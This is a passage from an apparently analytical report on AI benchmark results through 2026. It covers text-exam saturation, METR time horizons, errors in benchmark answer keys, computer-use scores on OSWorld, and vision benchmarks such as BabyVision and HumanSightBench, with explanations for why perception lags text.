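| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

The fairest comparison with the original 8% is therefore the 60.9% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored without tools.

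About 14% of the questions include an image, and developers usually publish only one score for the whole exam. Claude Fable 5.2's score on the text questions must be between 70%, if it answered every image question correctly, and 86%, if it missed them all. Either way, most of the rise since early 2025 must have come from text questions.

The exam has no good human baseline. At least one specialist knew the answer to each question, but no individual would do well across all the subjects. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because few people are qualified to check such specialised answers.

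### Whether text scores have levelled off

With tools, three successive models in the table scored about 65%, within half a point of one another, and the fourth scored nine points higher. Scores without tools kept rising across those first three models, an early sign that the models were still improving.

GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath Tier 4 are now saturated, as MMLU and MATH were before them, with little room left for scores to rise. Progress has not stagnated on any of the three exams.

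Progress on longer text-based tasks has also not slowed. METR estimates models' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. In a 2026 update, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

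The estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR changed the set of tasks and the software for running them, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates are also nearing the limit of what the tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the set has too few tasks that long.

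### Wrong answers in text tests

Stanford HAI's AI Index states that 42% of questions are invalid in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but this is probably a mistake. The chart's caption labels the figure "precision@50", which measures how well a program finds faulty questions rather than the share of questions that are faulty.

The figure comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Their program looks for questions with odd patterns of results. On a sound test of a single ability, a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get the others right. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, the answer key may be wrong. The researchers applied this to 90 models' results on GSM8K and had an expert check the 50 most suspicious questions. Precision@50 is the share of those 50 that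 were faulty, so it doesn't directly measure the error rate in the rest of the test.

The 42% figure seems to be wrong even as a precision. Truong and colleagues report a highest precision of 84% across nine benchmarks, and their chart shows the number of faulty questions beside each bar. Since 84% of 50 is 42, the AI Index appears to have copied the count and added a percent sign.

The real error rate in GSM8K is much lower. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports removing 26 of 300 sampled questions and correcting the answer to one more, or 9% in total, but elsewhere gives the rate as 5%. Truong and colleagues used a larger set of labels that marks 88 of 997 questions (also about 9%) as invalid, and their expert found 16 more invalid questions.

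Automatic grading can cause more problems than the questions themselves. Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions to be invalid, 28 of them because of grading faults. For one question about the price of popsicles, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the test was revised and second afterwards.

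Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks, inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. Their counts of faulty questions are minimums because they did not inspect questions on which every model matched the answer key. They discarded 66 of 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0, the reading test on which a BERT-based system passed the human score in 2019. One of the discarded questions was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" They discarded the largest share from the study's only visual test, 352 of 600 questions about photographs, often because the answer was unclear from the picture.

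### Text tasks on which people still lead

Removing faulty questions also exposed real mistakes by models. Vendrow and colleagues found that on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no leading model of January 2025 answered every question correctly. In one question, somebody stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the models had to say what "it" was. Most chose the pen instead of the coffee. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

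Most adults would presumably get these questions right, but the researchers did not test any people. The examples show that high scores can hide simple errors, but the models are almost two years old, and current models may no longer make these errors. It has become hard to find a short text test on which people clearly outscore the best models.

People keep a clearer lead on longer and messier work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often models complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so professionals still do better on most projects, though Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9%. Many of the projects involve design as well as text, so the index is an imperfect test of language.

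METR found that models perform substantially worse when reviewers assess the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. This fits the idea that training on checkable answers helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked.

### Time horizons in other domains

METR's July 2025 study compared progress across domains by converting scores on nine existing benchmarks, together with data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, into time horizons. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. A logistic curve with a correction for guessing describes this:

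$$p = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta/\ln 2}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls with task length. Without guessing, the model has a 50% chance of success on a task of length $h$, and doubling the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\beta$. At the typical $\beta$ of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task.

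| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

The data behind these figures vary in detail. For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones. For others, including OSWorld, it had only an overall score, so it assumed $\beta$ was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Some of the human times are also approximate. One METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems from MATH and got 24 right. For a programming benchmark, he used his rough memory of practising for job interviews. METR calls any single result fairly noisy and puts more trust in the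 overall pattern.

A video's length hardly affected how difficult the questions about it were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating the trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR rejected that interpretation because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments, which a person can find by skipping through it. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, and the length of those parts made little or no difference.

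For self-driving, METR used drivers' reports of how far Tesla's system went before a person had to take over. If failures come at a constant rate, with an average of $k$ minutes between them, the chance of driving for $t$ minutes without one is $e^{-t/k}$. The time horizon is the value of $t$ at which this chance is 50%, which is $k \ln 2$. It doubled about 0.6 times a year, the slowest progress of any domain in the study. This is weak evidence about vision, since driving also requires planning and control, and owners may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

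### How far behind computer use was

A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind ($\log_2 40$ to $\log_2 100$). The lag in time depends on how quickly horizons double.

| Doubling time | Lag if 40 times shorter | Lag if 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (software since 2024) | 16 months | 19 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 7 months (software, 2019 to 2025) | 37 months | 47 months |

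METR's own estimate that computer use lags software by about two years matches the four-month rate. If the software horizon was about 100 minutes in March 2025, the computer-use horizon was between 1 and 2.5 minutes. That is slightly below the software horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's revised estimates for the original GPT-4, released two years earlier.

Models' difficulty with images was only part of the problem. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of 550 failed attempts included a click in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. But the horizon was about as short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying text instead of a screenshot. Both tests require a long series of correct actions, which may explain more of the gap than the images do.

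### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer to complete tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. It has 361 tasks in common use, which take people a median of about 112 seconds. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* reported in April 2024 that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The AI Index puts the best score of 2025 at 66.3%. By June 2026, three Anthropic models had scored between 85.0% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, according to R&D World.

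Progress was fast, but slower than forecasters had expected. In 2025, when the best score was 42.5%, Epoch AI expected models to pass 85% by the end of the year, but they took about six months longer. On MATH and MMLU, forecasters had mostly underestimated progress.

A score of 85% does not show that models are better with computers than people in general, because the human testers were college students who did not always know the programs. They also took the original test. XLANG Lab has since revised it, changing most of the instructions, after collecting about 300 reported problems. Epoch AI then found serious errors in about 10% of the current tasks, which puts the ceiling near 90%, so the test is close to saturation.

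OSWorld is also a poor test of vision. Epoch AI estimates that a model can complete 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and can avoid much of the clicking in another 30% by writing short programs. A model that gets better at writing code will therefore score higher even if its vision does not improve.

### OSWorld 2.0 and the lag in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while a new email changes what the claim should include. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 each, and scored 54.8% when partly finished work also counted. The same model scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified.

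These two scores look contradictory, but METR's curve roughly reconciles them. If every task took the median time $t$ and guessing never worked, a score $s$ would imply a time horizon of

$$h = t \times 2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)/0.6}$$

| Date | Test | Score | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OSWorld | 12.2% | 12 seconds |
| First half of 2025 | OSWorld | 42.5% | 1.3 minutes |
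| End of 2025 | OSWorld | 66.3% | 4 minutes |
| June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified (Claude Opus 4.8) | 83.4% | 12 minutes |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 20.6% | 20 minutes |

Two very different tests imply horizons of 12 and 20 minutes for the same model. Going from 12 seconds to 12 minutes in 26 months takes about six doublings, or one roughly every four months. This supports METR's finding that AI was improving about as fast at computer use as at software tasks.

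These figures allow a new estimate of how far computer use lags behind software. In METR's revised estimates for software tasks, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of 60 minutes. The software horizon therefore passed 12 to 20 minutes between those dates, which puts computer use 16 to 25 months behind in June 2026, close to the two years that METR estimated in 2025.

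The calculation is rough because it ignores the spread of task lengths and the OSWorld tasks changed over that time. The 20-minute figure may also be too high. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. The models in that comparison completed none of the tasks longer than 163 minutes.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare. Vellum reports that Claude Fable 5.1, tested on modified task files, completed 41.7% of the tasks and scored 77.9% with partial credit. By November 2026, Anthropic listed 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, but that score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that need no internet connection. Scores also differ between versions of the benchmark. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on an offline set of OSWorld 2.0 tasks and 79.5% on an offline set of OSWorld 2.1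 tasks.

Clicking in the right place now seems to be a smaller obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a button or menu on a crowded screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, models were weakest at working out unstated information, keeping track of many items, and noticing when something had changed. GPT-5.5 avoided much of the visual work by putting 78% of its effort into code and files.

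## 2026: Vision models gain quickly but remain below people on easy visual tasks

Few developers still report the perception tests of 2024, so the best evidence of what vision-language models can see in 2026 comes from newer tests. Three are detailed enough to examine closely: BabyVision (January), Humanity's Sixth Sense (October) and HumanSightBench (November). In each, the best model scored between 49% and 66% on questions that people nearly always got right.

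Those scores are rising fast from a low start. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, scored 30.0%, while GPT-6 Astra, from that autumn, scored 53.6%. On BabyVision, however, much of the gain came from letting models write programs that examine the picture.

### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The team picked about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones and had annotators write a question for each. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The 388 questions include finding the piece that completes a shape, following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks and working out what a folded sheet of paper will look like. The paper describes no step that removed questions models could answer, so less of the gap between models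 and people comes from such filtering than on some other tests.

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. About two-thirds of the questions are not multiple choice. If the rest have four options each, random guessing would score about 9%, and Gemini closed 48% of the gap between that score and the adults' average.

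The results varied a lot by task. Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following question, where most other models scored near zero. But it counted blocks correctly only 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes.

ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, shows a similar gap. The best model scored 50.6%, compared with about 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index.

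Chen and colleagues also compared models with children on a much shorter test of 20 questions. Twenty children each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took the test during a 45-minute lesson. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently scored above that level, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points.

On a 20-question test, 20 percentage points is four questions. The comparison is good evidence that small children can do such tasks, but it is too coarse to match a model's visual ability to a child's age. No child took the full benchmark, on which Gemini scored 49.7%.

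### Size and training on BabyVision

Larger versions of the same model generally scored higher on BabyVision, but the scores rose slowly with size. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. KidVis had found a weaker effect of size, but many of the models it tested scored close to chance. The Qwen3-VL models were not far above chance either, so BabyVision may also understate the effect of size.

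Chen and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the method that probably raised text scores. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,400 new questions in BabyVision's style, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved most at completing flat patterns, from 23.3% to 45.0%. Its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, a difference of one question in 83.

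Their explanation is that models turn a picture into something like words before they reason about it. This preserves a rule such as "each shape rotates by 90 degrees" but loses the exact course of a winding line, so longer reasoning helps models apply rules but not follow lines. This is plausible, but one small model trained for three days is weak evidence that line following is hard to train. Much smaller transformers have learned to trace curves when researchers trained them directly on the task, and newer models trace lines far better on HumanSightBench.

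Some of these puzzles are easier to answer by drawing, so the researchers asked three image generators to mark the solution on 280 of the pictures. Google's NanoBanana-Pro scored highest, at 18.3%, and none of the three drew a correct route through any maze.

### BabyVision scores with and without Python

LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard listed Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 first in June 2026 with 68.5%, about 19 points above January's best score of 49.7%. According to Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K2.6*, the model scored 68.5% when it could write and run Python programs and 39.8% when it could not. The leaderboard does not mention that the 68.5% score was achieved with Python.

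| Model | Without tools | With Python | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% | 23.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5% | 40.5% | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% | – |

The Kimi K3 figure comes from NVIDIA's page for the model, which repeats results that NVIDIA's partner reported. The other figures come from Moonshot AI, which ran the Python tests of its competitors' models itself.

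Without tools, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only two points higher than the Gemini model that led in January. OpenAI's score rose 15 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but this only matched Google's earlier model. From Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's score rose 3 points without Python and 28 points with it, so the model mainly got better at using code to analyze images.

As on ZeroBench, Python helps because the answer can be worked out from the pixels. A program can compare two shapes exactly or follow a line one pixel at a time. On MMMU-Pro, Python added less than a point to the scores of both Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

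The higher scores with tools are useful to someone who only needs the right answer, but the scores without tools are a fairer comparison with human vision, since people solve most of these puzzles by looking. Without tools, the best model in the table was still more than 40 points behind people. With Python, Kimi K3 got about 14 questions in 100 wrong, compared with 6 for the adults.

Exam scores are also a poor guide to performance on such puzzles. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7 points below GPT-5.4 on MMMU-Pro but 35 points below it on BabyVision.

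### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Guo and colleagues designed Humanity's Sixth Sense to test what people infer from a picture, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. They rejected questions that a sharp close-up would settle and questions that need special knowledge. The test is broader than perception benchmarks such as BabyVision, whose questions are about what is in a picture. It has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a silent video.

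Twenty annotators answered in their own words, as the models did, and scored 93.1%. The published figures are consistent with one answer per task and 486 of 522 correct, so each person probably answered about 26 tasks. The annotators said they were unsure on 63 tasks but got 85.7% of those right. The tasks passed a unanimous review, which favours a high human score, but the builders don't describe removing tasks that models could solve.

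GPT-6 Astra did best of the 25 models. If its score of 6.6% without the images and videos is the floor, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{53.6 - 6.6}{93.1 - 6.6} = 54\%$$

The same calculation for each part of the test shows where the model is weakest.

| Part of the test | People | GPT-6 Astra | Without the picture | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | 97.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% | 56% |
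| Physical space | 94.9% | 53.6% | 5.5% | 54% |
| Social situations | 89.1% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 49% |
| Abstract patterns and context | 89.2% | 55.6% | 6.5% | 59% |
| All images | 94.1% | 55.6% | 2.4% | 58% |
| All videos | 91.9% | 51.1% | 11.7% | 49% |

The floor is probably a little low, because the model was told not to guess in the test without pictures. It still guessed sometimes. When asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, it correctly answered "behind" on one attempt but was wrong on two others. Raising the floor to 10% would lower the overall share only from 54% to 52%.

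A few of the official answers are disputable. GPT-6 Astra answered that two more books would not fit on a shelf, but the official answer is that they would if someone pushed the other books together and stood them more upright. It also answered that an earthquake had caused a heap of rubble, but the official answer is that the picture does not show the cause. People's answers matched the official ones 93.1% of the time, however, so such cases cannot explain a gap of 40 points.

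The choice of scoring model makes little difference either. Three scoring models, each from a different company, gave GPT-6 Astra between 50.8% and 54.2%, and all three ranked the five models they checked in the same order.

### Why models failed

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause.

| Main cause | All failures | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive clue | 21.3% | 15.2% | 28.1% |
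| Misidentified an object, person or role | 19.9% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Misread which way something faces | 12.0% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9% | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Misread a hidden quantity, such as weight | 7.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 4.4% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
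| Drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts | 5.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| Gave no definite answer | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The researchers attribute 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to missing or misreading what a scene only implies, and few to faulty logic. They include missed clues in the 41%. If those were counted as perception errors instead, perception would account for about three-quarters of the failures.

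One question showed a small robot lying upside down and asked what would have to happen for it to move by itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program, but did not mention that it had to be turned over. On another question, GPT-6 Astra answered that the letter T on a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell. The two lined up in the photograph, but the letter was not above the stop sign.

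Models from different companies tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. This suggests a weakness in how developers currently build and train models rather than a fault in one company's image encoder.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, assigned the causes of the errors based on the question, the official answer and the model's answer. A short wrong answer often reveals little about where the mistake arose. For example, a model that names the wrong person may have failed to see someone, or may have seen everyone and misjudged their roles.

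### More reasoning, more frames and more tools

Models wrote an average of about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per task, though people find the questions intuitive. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest added about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On individual parts of the test, a lower setting often scored higher than the highest one, though many of these differences are small enough to be chance. The largest drop that Guo and colleagues highlight, 14 points for GPT-6 Astra, is a difference of seven tasks out of 50, each attempted once.

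GPT-6 Astra scored roughly 40% at its lowest reasoning setting, above the 30.0% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached at its highest, so longer reasoning does not explain the progress between OpenAI's models.

Models do poorly on video partly because most of them receive it as a series of still frames. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% on the video tasks with 10 frames per video, 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500. Other models gained between 6 and 9 points over the same range, with most of the gain coming by 100 or 200 frames. Models that accept few frames, such as GLM-5.3 Flash with its limit of 60, are at a disadvantage.

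Some models improved more with tools than with extra reasoning. The researchers ran four models on 388 of the tasks inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model run commands, crop images and extract frames from a video.

| Model | Tool program | Single answer | With tools | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
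| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

Guo and colleagues call such gains modest, a description that fits Codex better than Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 gained 20 points, but it used about 44,000 tokens of reasoning per task. It is unclear whether the Codex models gained less because of the program, because of the models themselves or because they searched much less.

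In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to work out which team had won a rugby match. It first picked the wrong team because it misread a kneeling player as beaten. With tools, it answered correctly after extracting the frames that followed the final whistle and enlarging a small group of players, which showed them celebrating.

Tools did not help the models judge depth. Across the four models, total failures fell from 944 to 759 with tools, but cases in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. One task asked where a hanging light bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind the man." With tools, it drew a vertical line through the bulb, measured it to a fraction of a pixel and concluded that the bulb would hit the man's head. But a line on a photograph cannot show how far back the bulb hangs.

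This may explain why Python raised BabyVision scores so much. Many of its puzzles are flat drawings that a program can measure completely, whereas in a photograph the model still has to judge distance itself.

### HumanSightBench

Su and colleagues tested visual perception with 2,876 questions about reading text, comparing shapes, following lines, judging direction and counting. The three adults who checked each question had 60 seconds to answer it and could zoom in on the picture. The researchers also removed questions answerable without the picture.

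GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 37.2%.

| Category | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine differences | 181 | 46.4% | 83.4% |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 57.9% | 82.5% |
| Following lines and contours | 118 | 29.7% | 66.9% |
| Recognising objects, colours and actions | 201 | 38.3% | 66.7% |
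| Direction and mirror images | 172 | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Reading text | 1,318 | 28.8% | 58.0% |
| Counting and locating | 164 | 11.6% | 31.7% |

Counting alone was harder still, and the best of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 27.5%. In an earlier round of tests, all eight failed 62% of the counting questions on every attempt. On line tracing, GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of questions and GPT-5.6 Sol 28%. That group has only 25 questions, but GPT-6 Astra solved 14 more of them, so the models' trouble with tangled lines looks much less permanent than it did in January.

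The examples suggest several kinds of failure. Four leading models read the invented word "cirto" in a comic-book bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", presumably because that word fits the setting. The same models mistook a panda hidden in zigzag stripes for a cat, a tiger or a fox. In three attempts to count the rings of one colour, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, when the right answer was 106.

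The ring question also may not count as easy. Picking out and counting 106 rings within a minute takes speed and care, even for someone who sees every ring perfectly. The builders meant to remove questions that need extensive counting, but they seem to have missed at least this one.

Two features of the test push its headline score in opposite directions. Accepting a right answer from any of three attempts raises it. If every attempt at every question had the same independent chance of success $p$, a score of 65.6% would imply

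$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.656, \qquad p = 0.30$$

If a model instead gave the same answer each time, its score on a single attempt would also be 65.6%. The paper does not report the actual single-attempt score, which lies between 30% and 65.6%. The rule for people was much stricter, since all three reviewers had to be right.

Removing the questions that models had mastered lowers the score, but Su and colleagues do not say how many they removed or which models they used. If they removed one question for each one they kept, and GPT-6 Astra could answer all the removed ones, its score on the whole collection would be 83%. Part of the gap between its 65.6% and the human score of 100% therefore comes from how the questions were selected, which affected both scores.

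PerceptionBench, another test from 2026, also targets models' weak points. According to Su and colleagues, its developers used the mistakes models made on other benchmarks to decide which skills the questions should test.

Comparisons between models on the same questions remain useful despite the selection, though a model that helped with the filtering would have a disadvantage.

### Gains from one release to the next

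A benchmark published in January can show progress only slowly, as developers release new models and report their scores. Guo and colleagues instead tested older and newer models together, so their results already show several short histories of progress. The last column of the table gives the change in log-odds, the scale used earlier to compare forecasts with results.

| Model family | Scores, oldest to newest | Change (log-odds) |
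|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% | +0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% | +0.71 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 1.3 (Meta) | 24.5%, 37.4% | +0.61 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% | +0.39 |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 | 34.5%, 40.8% | +0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 21.6%, 21.0% | −0.04 |

Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the smallest changes are not meaningful, but the large ones are well outside that margin. Progress was uneven. OpenAI's Sol models did not improve for one release and then gained 15 points, while its Luna models never improved.

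These gains probably reflect real improvement, because the questions were new and developers had little chance to train on them, although some of the pictures were already online. BabyVision's questions, by contrast, have been public since January, so a developer could have trained on similar puzzles. The small training experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that such training can raise the score.

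Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which were released within months of each other, log-odds rose by 0.99 on Humanity's Sixth Sense and 1.17 on HumanSightBench. By comparison, the log-odds of the best MMLU score rose by 1.12 in the year to June 2023, a period of fast progress on text. Log-odds on different tests are not strictly comparable, and a steep rise between two models may not last, but gains this large show that progress on vision has not stagnated.

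The strongest evidence for stagnation comes from BabyVision without tools, where the highest score rose by only two points in the first half of 2026. But that evidence covers a short period and few models, and OpenAI's models improved a good deal over the same months.

Counting improved about as quickly as the test as a whole between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although Su and colleagues describe it as the clearest ceiling in their results. Counting scores stay below 30% while overall scores rise past 60%, but counting also started much lower than other visual skills. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of the 131 counting questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 36, a change of 1.15 in log-odds, almost exactly the same as on the whole test.

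## Why text scores rose further than visual perception

GPT-6 Astra still missed about a third of the questions on HumanSightBench and nearly half of those on Humanity's Sixth Sense, while AI scores on text exams are already close to the maximum. Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference, and each implies a prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Data: text spells out human concepts and reasoning, while images hold detail that nobody has described | Labels for the missing detail should raise visual scores |
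| Architecture: the image encoder loses detail, or the language model ignores it | Either the encoder's output lacks the answer, or a simple program can read it there |
| Training effort: developers trained hardest on skills with checkable answers and paying customers | The same effort on a visual skill should bring similar gains |
| Measurement: builders pick visual questions that people find easy and text questions that experts find hard | Models should also do badly on easy text questions |
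| Evolution: seeing feels easy only because evolution had so long to perfect it | Machines should master perception late |

### LeCun's argument about data

The best-known advocate of the data explanation is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who now chairs AMI Labs, a company working on an alternative to language models. He argues that text contains too little information for a system to learn how the physical world works. He now estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight alone (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*).

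His earlier figures favoured the child by 50 to 1. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied out the calculation, which multiplies a small child's waking time by the capacity of the optic nerves:

$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ million fibres} \times 10 \text{ bytes} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

The current version implies about one byte per fibre per second instead of ten. Other estimates are that the optic nerves carry 1 to 10 megabits per second. At those rates, the child would receive between 7 and 72 trillion bytes, which is less than the text on the internet.

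Some critics object that most visual data is redundant. In *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum discussion of a similar estimate, one participant points out that the eye discards most of what it receives before anything reaches the optic nerve. LeCun's figure already accounts for this, since it counts only what the nerve carries. The participant also points out that another look at a bedroom wall teaches a person almost nothing, and this objection does apply to the figure. LeCun replies that redundancy lets a system learn without labels, because it can predict one part of a scene from another.

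The amount of data alone is a poor explanation, because image models have already trained on a lot of it. Google's ViT-G/14 trained on up to three billion photographs. At 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each photograph takes about 150,000 bytes, so the full set is about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, several times the child's total. This comparison overstates the model's data relative to the child's, because the eye compresses its signal and the pixel count is uncompressed. Still, if LeCun is right, the kind of data must matter more than the amount. A child sees continuous motion and can pick things up, while ViT-G/14 was trained on unconnected still images.

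LeCun's argument about prediction is stronger. A language model can assign a probability to each of its 50,000 or so possible next tokens. A video model would have to do this for every possible next frame, and even a frame of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{3072}$ possible versions, a number with more than 7,000 digits. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised that such a simple method worked so well for text.

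Models can avoid the enormous number of possible frames by predicting one colour value at a time, as Henighan and colleagues' models did. But nearly all of what they then learn to predict is detail that doesn't affect what the picture shows. Text has much less of this detail, because people mostly write down what they think matters.

LeCun proposes that models predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels. Brown University (2026) reports that he wants such models to learn from images, video and other noisy data, and to predict what would follow from an action. The results so far are not decisive. The largest version of Meta's V-JEPA 2, which uses his design, scored 77.3% on the video benchmark Something-Something v2, only two points above the June 2022 record.

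### Whether the encoder or the language model loses the detail

When a vision-language model misreads a picture, its image encoder may have dropped the detail, or its language model may have failed to use it. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a probe, a small program trained to read one fact from a network's internal vectors. If the probe finds the fact but the model still answers wrongly, the encoder probably kept the fact.

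*Vision language models are blind*, the 2024 study of lines and circles, found that simple probes could determine from the encoder's output whether two circles overlapped, although the models that received this output often could not.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on six tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*. They joined four image encoders to the same language model without altering the encoders, then measured how well each encoder did alone. In the matching task, one photograph has a marked point and a second has four candidate points. To test an encoder alone, they chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The scores below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

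| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
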